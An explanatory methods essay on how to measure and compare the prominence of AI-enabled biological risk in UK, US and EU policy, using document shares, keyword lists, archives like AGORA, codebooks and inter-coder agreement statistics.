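# Measuring and Comparing the Prominence of AI Risks in Government Policy Across Jurisdictions

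## What policy prominence means and what would count as measuring it

Policy prominence is the share of a government's limited attention, money, staff and law that goes to one issue. Analysts of AI policy often use this idea, usually under other names, as when they write that a government prioritizes one danger from artificial intelligence and neglects another. These dangers include cyberattacks, job losses, disinformation, discrimination and AI systems that their makers can no longer control. Another that comes up often is AI-enabled biological risk, the possibility that an AI model gives someone the knowledge or practical help to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Officials also classify it under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), a group of weapons and hazards that governments have long handled together.

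The claim that Britain gives AI biological risk more weight than the United States or the European Union does could mean that British policy documents devote more words to the subject, that Britain spends more money on it, that more people in British government work on it, or that British law is stricter about it. These measures can rank the three jurisdictions differently. Britain seems at first to lead on spending. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the American government's AI testing center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although that covers all of the center's work and not just biology. The EU is probably ahead on law, because its AI Act of 2024 puts binding duties on developers of the most capable models, while the British and American testers have worked mostly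 with developers' consent. Someone who cites the budget and someone who cites the statute can both be right, but they may keep disagreeing if neither says what "weight" means.

Nearly every version of the claim mentions three public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. It has no statutory powers and relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, and the Commission can impose fines. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The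 Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". None of the listed tasks lets it compel a developer or hold back a release. Its place in government is also unsettled. It has no permanent head, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*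 (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move there. Most of the center's published work uses the abbreviation CAISI, which remains the handier name.

### A share of something limited

*Comparative Policy Agendas* (Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman, 2019) starts from the observation that a government cannot identify and tackle every problem at once, so it matters which ones it takes up and which it ignores. The prominence of a risk is therefore relative. It is *x*/*X*, where *x* is what a government devotes to that risk and *X* is what it devotes to all the issues that compete with it.

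Suppose country A spends 8 million a year on testing models for biological misuse, out of 80 million for AI safety, while country B spends 5 million out of 10 million. A has the larger testing capacity, judged by the amount spent. But B gives this testing much higher priority, since it receives half of B's AI safety budget and only a tenth of A's. People often mix up these two comparisons when they discuss which country "takes biological risk more seriously".

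The choice of total, or denominator, also matters. B's 5 million is half of its AI testing budget but might be a tiny share of its biodefense budget. A comparison needs the same kind of total in each place, ideally of something limited, such as money or staff. Text is hardly limited. A ministry can add a paragraph on biological weapons to its AI strategy without deleting the one on jobs, so a share of text is at best a proxy for what officials were thinking about. Law fits the definition worst. A duty to assess biological risk is either in force or not, and enacting one doesn't reduce the number of other duties a parliament can enact. The scarce resources are legislative time and the willingness to bind companies. For law, it makes more sense to ask which risks a statute names and how tightly it binds than to calculate a percentage.

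### Position, publicity, danger and results

Four neighboring ideas get mixed up with prominence.

The prominence of a risk in a government's policy is different from the government's position on regulating it. The task list of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) names only a few risks, and biosecurity is among them, which is a sign of prominence. The same list charges the center with representing American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". So a government can rank a risk high and still oppose most binding rules that might reduce it. An analyst who codes the United States as "low priority" because it opposes regulation is measuring its position rather than the prominence of the risk.

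AI risks can also be prominent in the news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared the AI risks covered by news outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They searched for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 with 40 AI-related keywords and could download 31,252 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described effects of AI, summarized each harmful effect, and sorted the harms into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications. Compared with 300 harms that the researchers had labeled by hand, the sorting had an average F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match.

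One of the seven domains, "malicious actors and misuse", appeared in 38.0% of the British articles and 31.1% of the American ones, which was the lowest share of the six countries. The differences were unlikely to be due to chance (chi-square test, p < 0.001). Misuse was the most common category in Britain and the second most common in the United States, after socioeconomic and environmental harm.

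This gives very little support to the claim about Britain. None of the six countries is in the EU, and the sample leaves out articles behind paywalls. The misuse category also pools disinformation, cyberattacks and targeted manipulation, so a country can score high on it without a single article about pathogens. In the American results, right-leaning outlets had the highest misuse share of any political group, 43.1%, but the researchers' examples from those outlets are about the government using AI to push a leftist agenda. Very few articles discussed AI advising terrorists on biological weapons, and those were in left-leaning outlets. At one point the researchers mistakenly write that "the U.K. deems" misuse the most important category, although they measured British news sites. Coverage may well push governments to act, but testing that requires measuring coverage and government action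 separately.

The size of the risk itself is a third idea. A government can put a lot of effort into a small risk or overlook a large one, and counting documents or staff does not show which it has done. The word "neglected" hides this distinction because it combines two claims, that a risk gets a small share of government attention and that it deserves a larger one. Measuring prominence can settle the first claim, but the second also requires an estimate of the risk, and experts disagree widely about the size of AI and biological risks.

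Prominence is also separate from policy success. Budgets, staff and mandates are inputs, and a team could spend half its time on biology without producing one usable test. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has. ABC News described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August 2026 why the center no longer released its reports on particular AI systems. CAISI has not gone completely silent, since NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a CAISI draft about evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI's help, which many biological evaluations try to estimate. A missing report does not show that the testing stopped or went badly.

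### From concept to score

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier 2001) describes a standard framework in political science for turning a concept into scores, with four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is the one meaning a researcher chooses and defines. Indicators are the things to count or classify, and scores are the results for particular cases. Researchers work down the levels and then back up, because odd scores often show that the indicator or the definition needs revising.

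The background concept is "weight" or "priority". The systematized concept is the share of a government's limited attention, money, staff and law that goes to AI-enabled biological risk, over a stated period and against a stated total. One deliberately crude indicator is the share of task groups in NIST's AI consortium that deal with biological risk. The consortium is a group of companies, universities and other organizations that advises on measuring AI. According to FedScoop, it will now work through six task groups, one of which deals with chemical and biological security, so the score is one in six, or about 17%.

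The 17% score has several problems as a measure of prominence. The group it counts covers chemistry as well as biology, and the six groups surely differ in size and effort. Outside volunteers fill the groups, so the split may reflect the members' interests as much as the government's. There is also no reason to expect AISI or the EU AI Office to have task groups at all. Some of these problems can be fixed, for example by weighting the groups by membership, but the last one means dropping the indicator for a three-way comparison, however accurate the 17% may be.

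Adcock and Collier also separate disputes about measurement from disputes about concepts. Their example is Mexico before 2000, when one party had governed for decades. Whether 5 out of 10 is the right score for its democracy depends on which definition of democracy the scale uses. If the definition is settled, the dispute is about measurement. Better indicators won't help if the critic thinks the definition leaves out something essential. The complaint that British strategy papers are "just words" could be either kind of dispute. It may mean that the word count is a bad indicator of attention, which evidence could show, or that attention without money should not count as priority, which is a view about the concept.

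An indicator is valid when its scores capture the concept the researcher means. A change in official terminology can make an indicator invalid. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of September 29, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order applies to websites, reports, correspondence and policy documents, but not to statutes, and agencies need not alter earlier papers, as the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines SI as the same set of technologies that federal law already calls AI. If an analyst counted how many executive documents mentioned "AI" near the word "biological" each quarter, the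 American count would drop from the last quarter of 2026, while the British and European counts would not. The analyst would conclude that Washington had lost interest, even if its priorities had not changed.

Recounting would not expose the error, because the count would be the same every time. The error also affects some counts more than others. Counts of statutes are unaffected, at least until Congress acts on the new legal definition that the order asks the president's science adviser to propose. Agencies are also switching terms unevenly. NIST's news listing, for example, includes a draft on "SI-Driven Uplift" close to a notice about "Using Artificial Intelligence" with its cybersecurity framework. Searching for both terms fixes this problem, but subtler changes in vocabulary cause the same kind of error and are harder to spot. For instance, the British and American institutes have both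 dropped "safety" from their names, and a search built around "AI safety" would lose documents in both countries at different dates.

The other requirement is reliability, which means that measuring the same thing again should give the same answer. Suppose two people read the same 100 British documents and mark those that discuss biological risk. One counts any mention of "CBRN" and marks 40, while the other requires an explicit reference to biology and marks 28. If Britain's true lead over the United States is about eight points, this 12-point gap means the ranking may depend on who did the reading. A written rule about "CBRN", agreed before anyone starts, would solve part of the problem. Random errors tend to average out over many documents, but less so in a jurisdiction with only a dozen relevant papers. Methodologists disagree about whether a measure with a lot of random error can still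 be called valid. Adcock and Collier use "validity" to mean freedom from systematic error, which pushes scores consistently in one direction, and their usage is more helpful for comparing governments.

The same indicator can mean different things in different countries, a problem that a one-country study can ignore. Adcock and Collier take an example from the sociologist Theda Skocpol. Scholars had long called the United States a latecomer to social welfare because it lacked Europe's programs, but Skocpol pointed out that it had veterans' benefits and support for mothers and children. Comparisons of policy on biological risk could easily make a similar mistake. NIST has CAISI coordinate its evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, and CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified. If those departments do much of the sensitive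 American work on biology, comparing CAISI with AISI will understate it. The remedy is to look wherever each country does the work and to defend that choice openly, because an analyst who can look in a different place in each country can choose the places that give a preferred result.

### The Comparative Agendas Project

The largest attempt to measure government attention across countries is the Comparative Agendas Project. It grew out of a 1993 book on American politics by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who wanted to follow issues such as nuclear power and pesticides over decades. Student coders worked quickly from titles and abstracts, recording the date, topic and a few other details for more than 22,000 media stories and 6,500 congressional hearings. Baumgartner and Jones then proposed a database of every congressional hearing since 1947, but the US National Science Foundation declined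 to fund it because it thought the task impossible. The American project now holds over a million records of government activity. Baumgartner and colleagues describe 21 sister projects, covering 18 countries, the EU, Florida and Pennsylvania, which share a codebook to keep the topics comparable.

Two features make it a good model for measuring prominence. The coders aim to classify every item in a series, whatever its subject, so a topic's share is measured against a complete total. They also code by issue and never by left or right. Baumgartner and colleagues defend that choice with the example of a minimum-wage bill, which may look left-wing but replace a higher minimum with a lower one, or make dismissals easier in exchange. Classifying bills and other government activities correctly as left or right takes deep knowledge of each country and period, and nobody has that for every activity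 of every government.

Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin (2015), in *The Comparative Policy Agendas Project*, objected that the project's codes record attention but not position, so a hearing that warns of a danger counts the same as one that ridicules it. Jones replied that the project is a measurement system, separable from the theories that he and Baumgartner had used it to test. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that the databases leave out position, and they invite other scholars to add it topic by topic, as some have done for abortion and stem-cell research.

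The objection is less damaging to measures of prominence than it might seem, because they are meant to capture attention, not position. It does rule out the common inference that a government that talks about a risk a great deal wants to do something about it. For example, a Senate hearing at which every witness called AI-enabled bioweapons a fantasy would raise that risk's prominence score.

A bigger limitation for AI is that the project's categories are coarse. Its published comparisons track subjects as broad as defense, health and the environment, and papers on AI and pathogens could fall under any of several headings. Measuring attention to this one risk requires finer codes, with denominators defined as carefully as the project defines them. An early three-country study from the project, co-authored by Baumgartner, concluded that the policy process had larger effects than differences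 between countries. Comparing a British strategy paper with an American statute may therefore mostly measure the difference between the two types of document.

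## Choosing the documents and counting the words

Counting words is the easiest way to measure prominence, because governments publish most of their policy papers and a computer can search thousands of them in seconds. The analyst chooses a corpus (the set of documents to search), a unit to count (documents, paragraphs or sentences), a list of search terms and a denominator. Each of these four choices can change which country ranks highest.

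### Document share and mention rate

Two simple formulas are in common use:

Document share = *d* / *D*

Mentions per thousand words = 1,000 × *m* / *W*

*D* is the number of documents in the corpus and *d* the number that mention the risk at least once. *W* is the number of words in the whole corpus and *m* the number of times the search terms occur. Here are the results for two invented countries:

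| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents (*D*) | 50 | 10 |
| Documents that mention the risk (*d*) | 20 | 2 |
| Words (*W*) | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Mentions (*m*) | 30 | 180 |
| Document share | 40% | 20% |
| Mentions per thousand words | 0.15 | 0.60 |

A leads by two to one on document share, but B leads by four to one on mentions. A mentions the risk often but briefly, while B rarely mentions it outside one 60,000-word strategy, which contains 170 of its 180 mentions. Without that strategy, B's document share falls to 11% and its rate to 0.04 per thousand words, and A leads on both measures. It's worth rerunning any text comparison without its largest document to check whether the ranking depends on that document alone.

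Document share is biased toward long documents. Suppose every paragraph in every country has an independent 1% chance of mentioning biological risk. A ten-paragraph memo has about a 10% chance of mentioning it (1 − 0.99^10), and a 300-paragraph regulation has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300). A government that writes longer documents would therefore have a higher document share even if it gave biological risk no more attention.

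Counting paragraphs removes most of this bias and also improves the search. A search for AI-enabled biological risk has to find a word for AI close to a word for biology. Searching whole documents would count a science strategy that discusses chatbots on page 3 and bird flu on page 80, while searching single sentences would miss "Such models could also help someone make a pathogen" when the word "AI" is in the sentence before. Paragraphs are a reasonable compromise. The accounting firm PwC analyzed national AI strategies paragraph by paragraph for a dashboard that Yelizarova (2022) describes in *Characterizing AI Policy using Natural Language Processing*. But American statutes break into subparagraphs of a few words, and an EU paragraph can fill half a page, so equal blocks of, say, 100 words may be fairer.

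Document counts and mention counts have diverged in real comparisons too. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 44 documents from American and Chinese governments and companies for *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. About twice as many were Chinese as American, yet the two countries supplied similar numbers of relevant quotations. The researchers attributed the variation in quotations between document types mainly to length and relevance. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, had an especially large number of quotations.

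### What the corpus leaves out

Many analysts start from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, rather than collecting every document themselves. Georgetown and Purdue researchers launched this collection of AI laws, regulations and standards in 2024. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) explains that a document must "directly and substantively" address AI to be included. This generally excludes older laws that are broad enough to cover AI, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, but a regulation applying that act to discriminatory AI would qualify.

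AGORA's rule keeps the archive to a manageable size, since almost any law might apply to AI somehow. But a government that relies on a general law against biological weapons will look less concerned about biological risk than one that puts the same prohibition in an AI bill. For example, Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon, whether or not AI is used, and the rule would exclude it.

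The rules also exclude documents that mention AI only in passing, or only in explanatory passages such as the "findings" at the start of an American bill. Annotators ignore these explanatory passages when they label the included documents. This suits a study of what the law requires, but lawmakers often use findings to say which dangers worry them. EU regulations have similar passages called recitals, which are numbered explanations that precede the articles. Recital 110 of the AI Act, for instance, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the dangers of the most capable models. An analyst who wants to measure attention should search the full text, which AGORA supplies for most of its documents, and count findings and recitals separately.

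AGORA covers governments unevenly. The *Documentation* from the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Georgetown group that maintains AGORA, says the aim is to include all enacted and proposed US federal laws and regulations since 2020, plus executive orders. Staff collect everything else ad hoc, and their next priorities are US states, Chinese central government documents and corporate commitments, not Britain or the EU. In July 2024, 140 of the 168 fully annotated documents were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which classifies AGORA's documents by risk, warns that they are mostly American, federal and proposed rather than enacted, and do not represent the world. If AGORA were used to calculate the share of EU documents that mention a given risk, the result would depend heavily on which EU documents staff happened to collect.

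Including proposed legislation can change how jurisdictions compare, because any member of Congress can introduce a bill and most bills die, whereas the Commission drafts nearly all EU legislation. Suppose the US has enacted 40 AI documents, of which 4 discuss biological risk, and members of Congress have introduced another 360, of which 72 do. The American share is 10% for enacted documents and 19% for all of them. If the EU's share is 15%, the US ranks below the EU on enacted documents alone but above it once proposals are included. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used 684 enacted and proposed federal documents from AGORA, and say that their results therefore measure mainly "documentary attention". They found that 112 of the documents (16%) touched on a category that combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.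 This figure fairly describes what American officials and legislators wrote, but it doesn't show how much of that became policy or how much concerned biology.

How an archive divides documents also affects their weights. AGORA's staff split up "packages", large laws in which AI is one subject among many, so each AI section of the annual US defense authorization act can become a separate document. The EU's AI Act is entirely about AI, so it would count as one document despite its 113 articles. Hung and colleagues' corpus includes a section of an American flood bill that names AI as a possible research priority for a weather fellowship program. In a share of documents, that section counts as much as the whole AI Act would. AGORA also divides most documents into segments, often individual sections, and counting those instead would give the AI Act a weight that better reflects its length. But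 the Act might then dominate the EU's figures, so it is safest to report both counts.

Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each government tells its own public. That choice suits a comparison of prominence. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which names biotechnology as an area of concern. Including it would add the same document to all three totals and raise biotechnology's share most in the smallest corpus.

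Researchers also have to decide whether to count every document issued in a period or only the policies now in force. President Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 AI order in January 2025, so it belongs only in the first count. AGORA labels each document as proposed, enacted or defunct, which makes either count possible. No public corpus includes secret papers.

### Twenty-four languages

EU laws are published in 24 official languages, including English, so an analyst can search the English versions. Documents from member countries are harder to search. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) lists Austria's AI strategy in German, Bulgaria's in Bulgarian and Cyprus's in Greek. An English-only search either leaves out such documents or, worse, counts them in the denominator but finds nothing in them, because German, for example, uses "KI" for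 "AI". In 2022, PwC's dashboard could handle only English documents, and Yelizarova asked readers to send translations.

Researchers can search documents in their original languages with word lists written by people who read those languages. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, had researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents. Translating everything into English by machine and running one list is cheaper, but the counts then depend partly on the translation. German "Biosicherheit", for example, can mean preventing either laboratory accidents or deliberate misuse, so the count depends on whether the software translates it as "biosafety" or "biosecurity". Translating a sample back into the original language will expose some of these errors. Word rates are also hard to compare between languages, since German uses one word, "Biowaffen", for "biological weapons". Comparing the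 share of documents that mention a risk avoids that problem.

Whichever method the analyst picks, other people need to be able to find the original documents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets a good example by recording each document's title in the local language, its adoption status and a link to the source.

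### The "Super Intelligence" order

A government can also change its vocabulary abruptly, as the White House did with its "Super Intelligence" order of September 29, 2026. The text printed by Hindustan Times commits the executive branch to "not acknowledge" the old terms where the rule applies. The State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

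The order causes errors in a keyword count both when the analyst builds the corpus and when they count the words. A corpus built by searching for "artificial intelligence" will miss a new agency document that uses only the new term. Even if the document is included, because a person chose it or because it also mentions "machine learning", a search for "AI" close to "biological" will find nothing in it. The list that Allaham and colleagues used for their news search includes "Artificial Intelligence", "Machine Learning" and "Large Language Model" but not "Super Intelligence". Applied to agency documents, it would still find the technical papers but miss press releases that use only the new name.

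Agencies did not all switch from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" on the same day, which makes the word counts harder to correct. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek article of December 6, found that officials had mostly complied but that both terms still appeared on department websites. The State Department's page about Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, calls it a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. An Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence for science lists 12 projects, half of which have "AI" in their names or descriptions.

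This unevenness can make a share look too high or too low. Suppose agencies publish 100 relevant documents in a quarter and 20 discuss biological risk, so the true share is 20%. After the order, 70 use only the new term and 30 still contain "AI". The old search gives 40% if 12 of those 30 discuss biological risk, but 10% if only 3 do. No fixed correction would work, because the result depends on which offices were slow to update their pages, and that may change every month.

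California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would keep the term too, except for models at or near superhuman ability. An American corpus that mixes federal agency papers, federal bills and state documents therefore contains at least two vocabularies from October 2026 on, so it would be sensible to report the agency papers separately. If biological risk seems to fade from agency papers that autumn but not from bills, the new vocabulary is the most likely explanation.

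The repair is to search for the old and new terms together, in every country and for the whole period, but the new terms need care:

- "Super intelligence", "superintelligence" and "super-intelligence" should all be on the list. The order uses two capitalized words, while the industry usually writes one.
- In industry and in most British and European documents, "superintelligence" means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability. This does little harm when the aim is to find documents about AI. In a count of attention to losing control of AI, it would turn routine American press releases into warnings.
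- "SI" is the international system of units, on which NIST is the American authority, and in Britain it's short for "statutory instrument". A search should count it only in documents that also spell out "Super Intelligence".
- Technical terms such as "language model" and "machine learning" are worth including, since the order doesn't affect them.

The analyst can test the new list by running it and the old one on documents from before September 29. The two should return almost the same set, and if the new list returns many more, the extra documents are probably about something else. The analyst will have to revisit the list if Congress adopts a new legal definition.

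### One concern, several names

Most differences in vocabulary arrive without an executive order. Biden's order asked for a report on how people might misuse AI to produce "CBRN threats", according to the list of its requirements in *Harnessing AI for efficient analysis of complex policy documents* (2024). The EU's AI Act puts duties on models with "systemic risk", and *LLM Harms* (2025) counts adversarial testing and incident reporting among them. Part of what worries officials in both cases is that a model might help someone make a pathogen, but neither phrase contains the letters "bio". The same words also have other uses:

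| Search term | In AI policy | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Stopping people from misusing or releasing pathogens | Keeping pests and animal diseases off farms, the usual sense in British farm policy and EU animal health law |
| CBRN | Weapons of four kinds, one of them biological | Emergency planning for chemical spills or radiation |
| Dual use | A model that could also help make weapons | Goods under export control, including computer chips |
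| Systemic risk | The AI Act's label for dangers from the most capable models | A chain of bank failures |
| Words beginning with "bio" | Bioweapons, biological misuse | Biometrics, a large subject in the AI Act |

Limiting the search to paragraphs that also contain a word for AI removes those about bank failures and most of those about bird flu. It doesn't remove a plan to detect crop pests with AI, which contains both "AI" and "biosecurity" but has nothing to do with weapons, or a paragraph on using AI to spot outbreaks, where AI is the remedy and not the risk. A person or a model has to read the paragraphs to exclude these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has separate glossary entries for "biosecurity" and "CBRN", and a count should also separate them. The analyst can give a low figure for explicitly biological terms and a high one that includes "CBRN" and "systemic risk".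 If Britain leads the EU only on the low figure, the lead may just reflect a difference in wording.

### Who picks the search terms

The analyst still has to think of the terms, and people are surprisingly bad at this. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, gave 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates, a sample from 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare" and asked for keywords that would pick out only the posts about Obamacare, the American health insurance law. The median person listed 8 words. The group listed 149 different words in total, 66% of which only one person thought of. When the researchers repeated the exercise with posts about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the figure was 59%, and no two people produced the same list.

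The lists also led to different findings, even though everyone had received the same instructions. The researchers used each of the 43 Boston lists to retrieve posts and then scored how positive or negative the language was. Some lists retrieved posts that were very negative on average, and others retrieved fairly positive posts, full of community spirit.

Policy analysts choosing search terms for strategy papers would probably disagree less than students choosing them for tweets, because official vocabulary is narrower and specialists know it better. But there are also fewer documents, and missing one term could exclude a third of the EU's relevant papers. King and colleagues note that a search is sure to avoid bias only if the rule for selecting documents is independent of whatever the analyst then measures. A list of search terms written by someone who reads mainly American documents fails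 that condition in a comparison of countries.

People are better at recognizing relevant words than recalling them, and King and colleagues built their method on this. The analyst first assembles a reference set of documents that are certainly on the subject and a larger search set that may contain more. A program learns to tell the two sets apart. Search-set documents that it misclassifies as reference documents probably resemble them. The program then ranks words by how well they distinguish these documents from the rest, and the analyst chooses words from the ranking, adds them to the keyword list and runs the program again.

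In a test on Boston posts, one run without any human choices put "fbi", "victim" and "terrorist" near the top of the relevant words, and "celtic" and "sox", from the names of local sports teams, among the irrelevant ones. It also put "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, among the irrelevant words, which shows why a person should make the final choice. For a comparison of AI policy, it would make sense to run the procedure separately on American, British and EU documents, so that it can pick up terms that only one government uses.

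Even a good keyword list finds a larger share of the relevant documents in some jurisdictions than in others. Suppose 20% of the documents in both the American and EU corpora discuss biological risk, but the list finds 90% of the relevant American documents and only 60% of the EU ones. If there are no false hits, the measured shares are 18% and 12%, and the six-point gap comes entirely from the list's uneven coverage.

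To catch this, the analyst can read some of the documents that the search did not return. Say the search finds 45 relevant EU documents and leaves out another 400. The analyst reads 100 of those 400 at random, and 5 turn out to be relevant. The search has then missed about 20 relevant documents and found roughly 69% of the total, although with a sample this small the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 45. A corpus of a few dozen documents is easier to read in full.

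## Coding what the documents say about each risk

In social science, coding means reading each passage and assigning it to a category. Coding can show whether a document mentions biological weapons in passing or sets out ten pages of obligations concerning them. A keyword search can show only that the document mentions them. The coder can be a person or a language model, and works from a codebook that lists the categories, defines each one and gives rules for doubtful cases.

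### What goes into the codebook

Several recent studies use the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Allaham and colleagues sorted news stories by the repository's seven broader domains. The list covers most of what officials worry about, but it has no category for biology. Biological weapons fall mainly under "cyberattacks, weapons development or use and mass harm". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines that category to include using AI to write malware, create or improve weapons of any kind, and cause mass harm with them. A bill on autonomous drones, a warning about AI-written malware and a plan to stop chatbots from explaining how to culture anthrax would all get the same code.

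Biology can also come up under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which includes systems that could help develop weapons, deceive people or copy themselves. An analyst interested in biology can keep MIT's list, so that the results stay comparable with other studies, and also record whether each passage in either category concerns the misuse of biology. Otherwise, a country could rank first on "weapons" because its documents discuss drones.

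The codebook also needs a scale. Hung and colleagues, who studied 684 US federal documents, used three levels:

- **None (1):** the document doesn't mention the risk.
- **Minimal (2):** it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most and describes no specific measures against it.
- **Good (3):** it sets out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

A document scores 2 or 3 only if it addresses the risk itself. For example, a document that sets up an AI oversight board doesn't count as covering "governance failure" unless it explains how such a board might fail.

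These levels combine length with substance, which usually but not always go together. Three pages on engineered pandemics may contain no specific measure, while the single sentence "No agency may buy a model that has not passed a test for biological misuse" contains one. The codebook should state which criterion takes precedence when they conflict. Legal texts tend to be terser than strategy papers, so a rule that rewards length would favor governments that publish more strategies.

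The MIT team began with five levels but moved to three because coders could apply them more reliably, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (learnbydoingwithsteven, 2026), a newsletter summary of the team's April update. But the coarser scale gives the same score, 3, to a one-paragraph testing requirement and a whole act on biological security.

Some analysts average the scores across related risks. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that scores laws and company policies from 0 to 3, gives the EU AI Act 0.5 on "Security & Conflict" and Anthropic's voluntary safety policy 2.3. But in a group of six risks, an average of 0.5 could mean that one risk scored 3 and the other five scored 0, or that three scored 1 and three scored 0. An analyst who wanted to know the score for one of those risks, such as biological weapons, couldn't tell from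 the average.

### How far coders agree

The simplest check on a codebook's reliability is the share of documents on which two coders agree, but coders also agree by luck, especially about a risk that few documents mention. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each coder says yes. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Suppose two people each decide whether 100 documents cover biological misuse:

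| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 documents, so *p*ₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would say yes 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time and no 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch labeled values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though they admitted that their cutoffs were arbitrary.

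Now suppose the risk is rarer. Each coder says yes to 6 documents, and they share only 2 of them. They still agree on 92 documents out of 100, more than before, but kappa falls to 0.29. Biological risk is probably rare in most collections of AI policy, so if a study reports only "92% agreement", its coders may still disagree about which documents should get a yes. An average kappa over all 24 risks can hide the same problem, so it is better to report kappa for each risk. For the three-level score, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between "none" and "good" as worse than one between "minimal" and "good".

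When a passage can carry several labels, researchers often use Jaccard similarity instead, which is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If a person labels a passage "weapons" and a model labels it "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities", the similarity is 1/2.

Two recent studies of company reports show how well language models can perform on these measures. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a model to code public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies against the 24 MIT risks. To check the model, people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages. Kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, depending on the person, and 0.43 to 0.72 between two people. Average Jaccard similarity for which risks a passage acknowledged was 0.51 to 0.76 between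 the model and a person and 0.48 to 0.64 between two people. The model therefore agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other, though agreement between people was fairly low. For the final results, a human reviewer checked the model's labels for every company and every risk.

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, got weaker results on a similar task. Their model classified passages from 9,821 annual reports of British listed companies, and they compared its labels with human labels on 474 passages. Jaccard similarity was 0.73 for the type of mention, such as whether the company was describing a risk or its own use of AI, but only 0.33 for ten categories of risk. The model found 97% of the passages that discussed a risk, and 82% of the passages it marked as discussing one did so. All 40 cases of actual harm that it reported were wrong. One person wrote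 the human labels and then revised them after seeing where the model disagreed, so the study did not measure how closely two people would have agreed.

In both studies, identifying which risk a text was about was harder than identifying whether it was about a risk at all. Comparing governments on biological risk depends on identifying the specific risk. Policy documents may be easier to code than company documents, because legislators usually have to define their terms while companies write vaguely about AI, but this needs testing.

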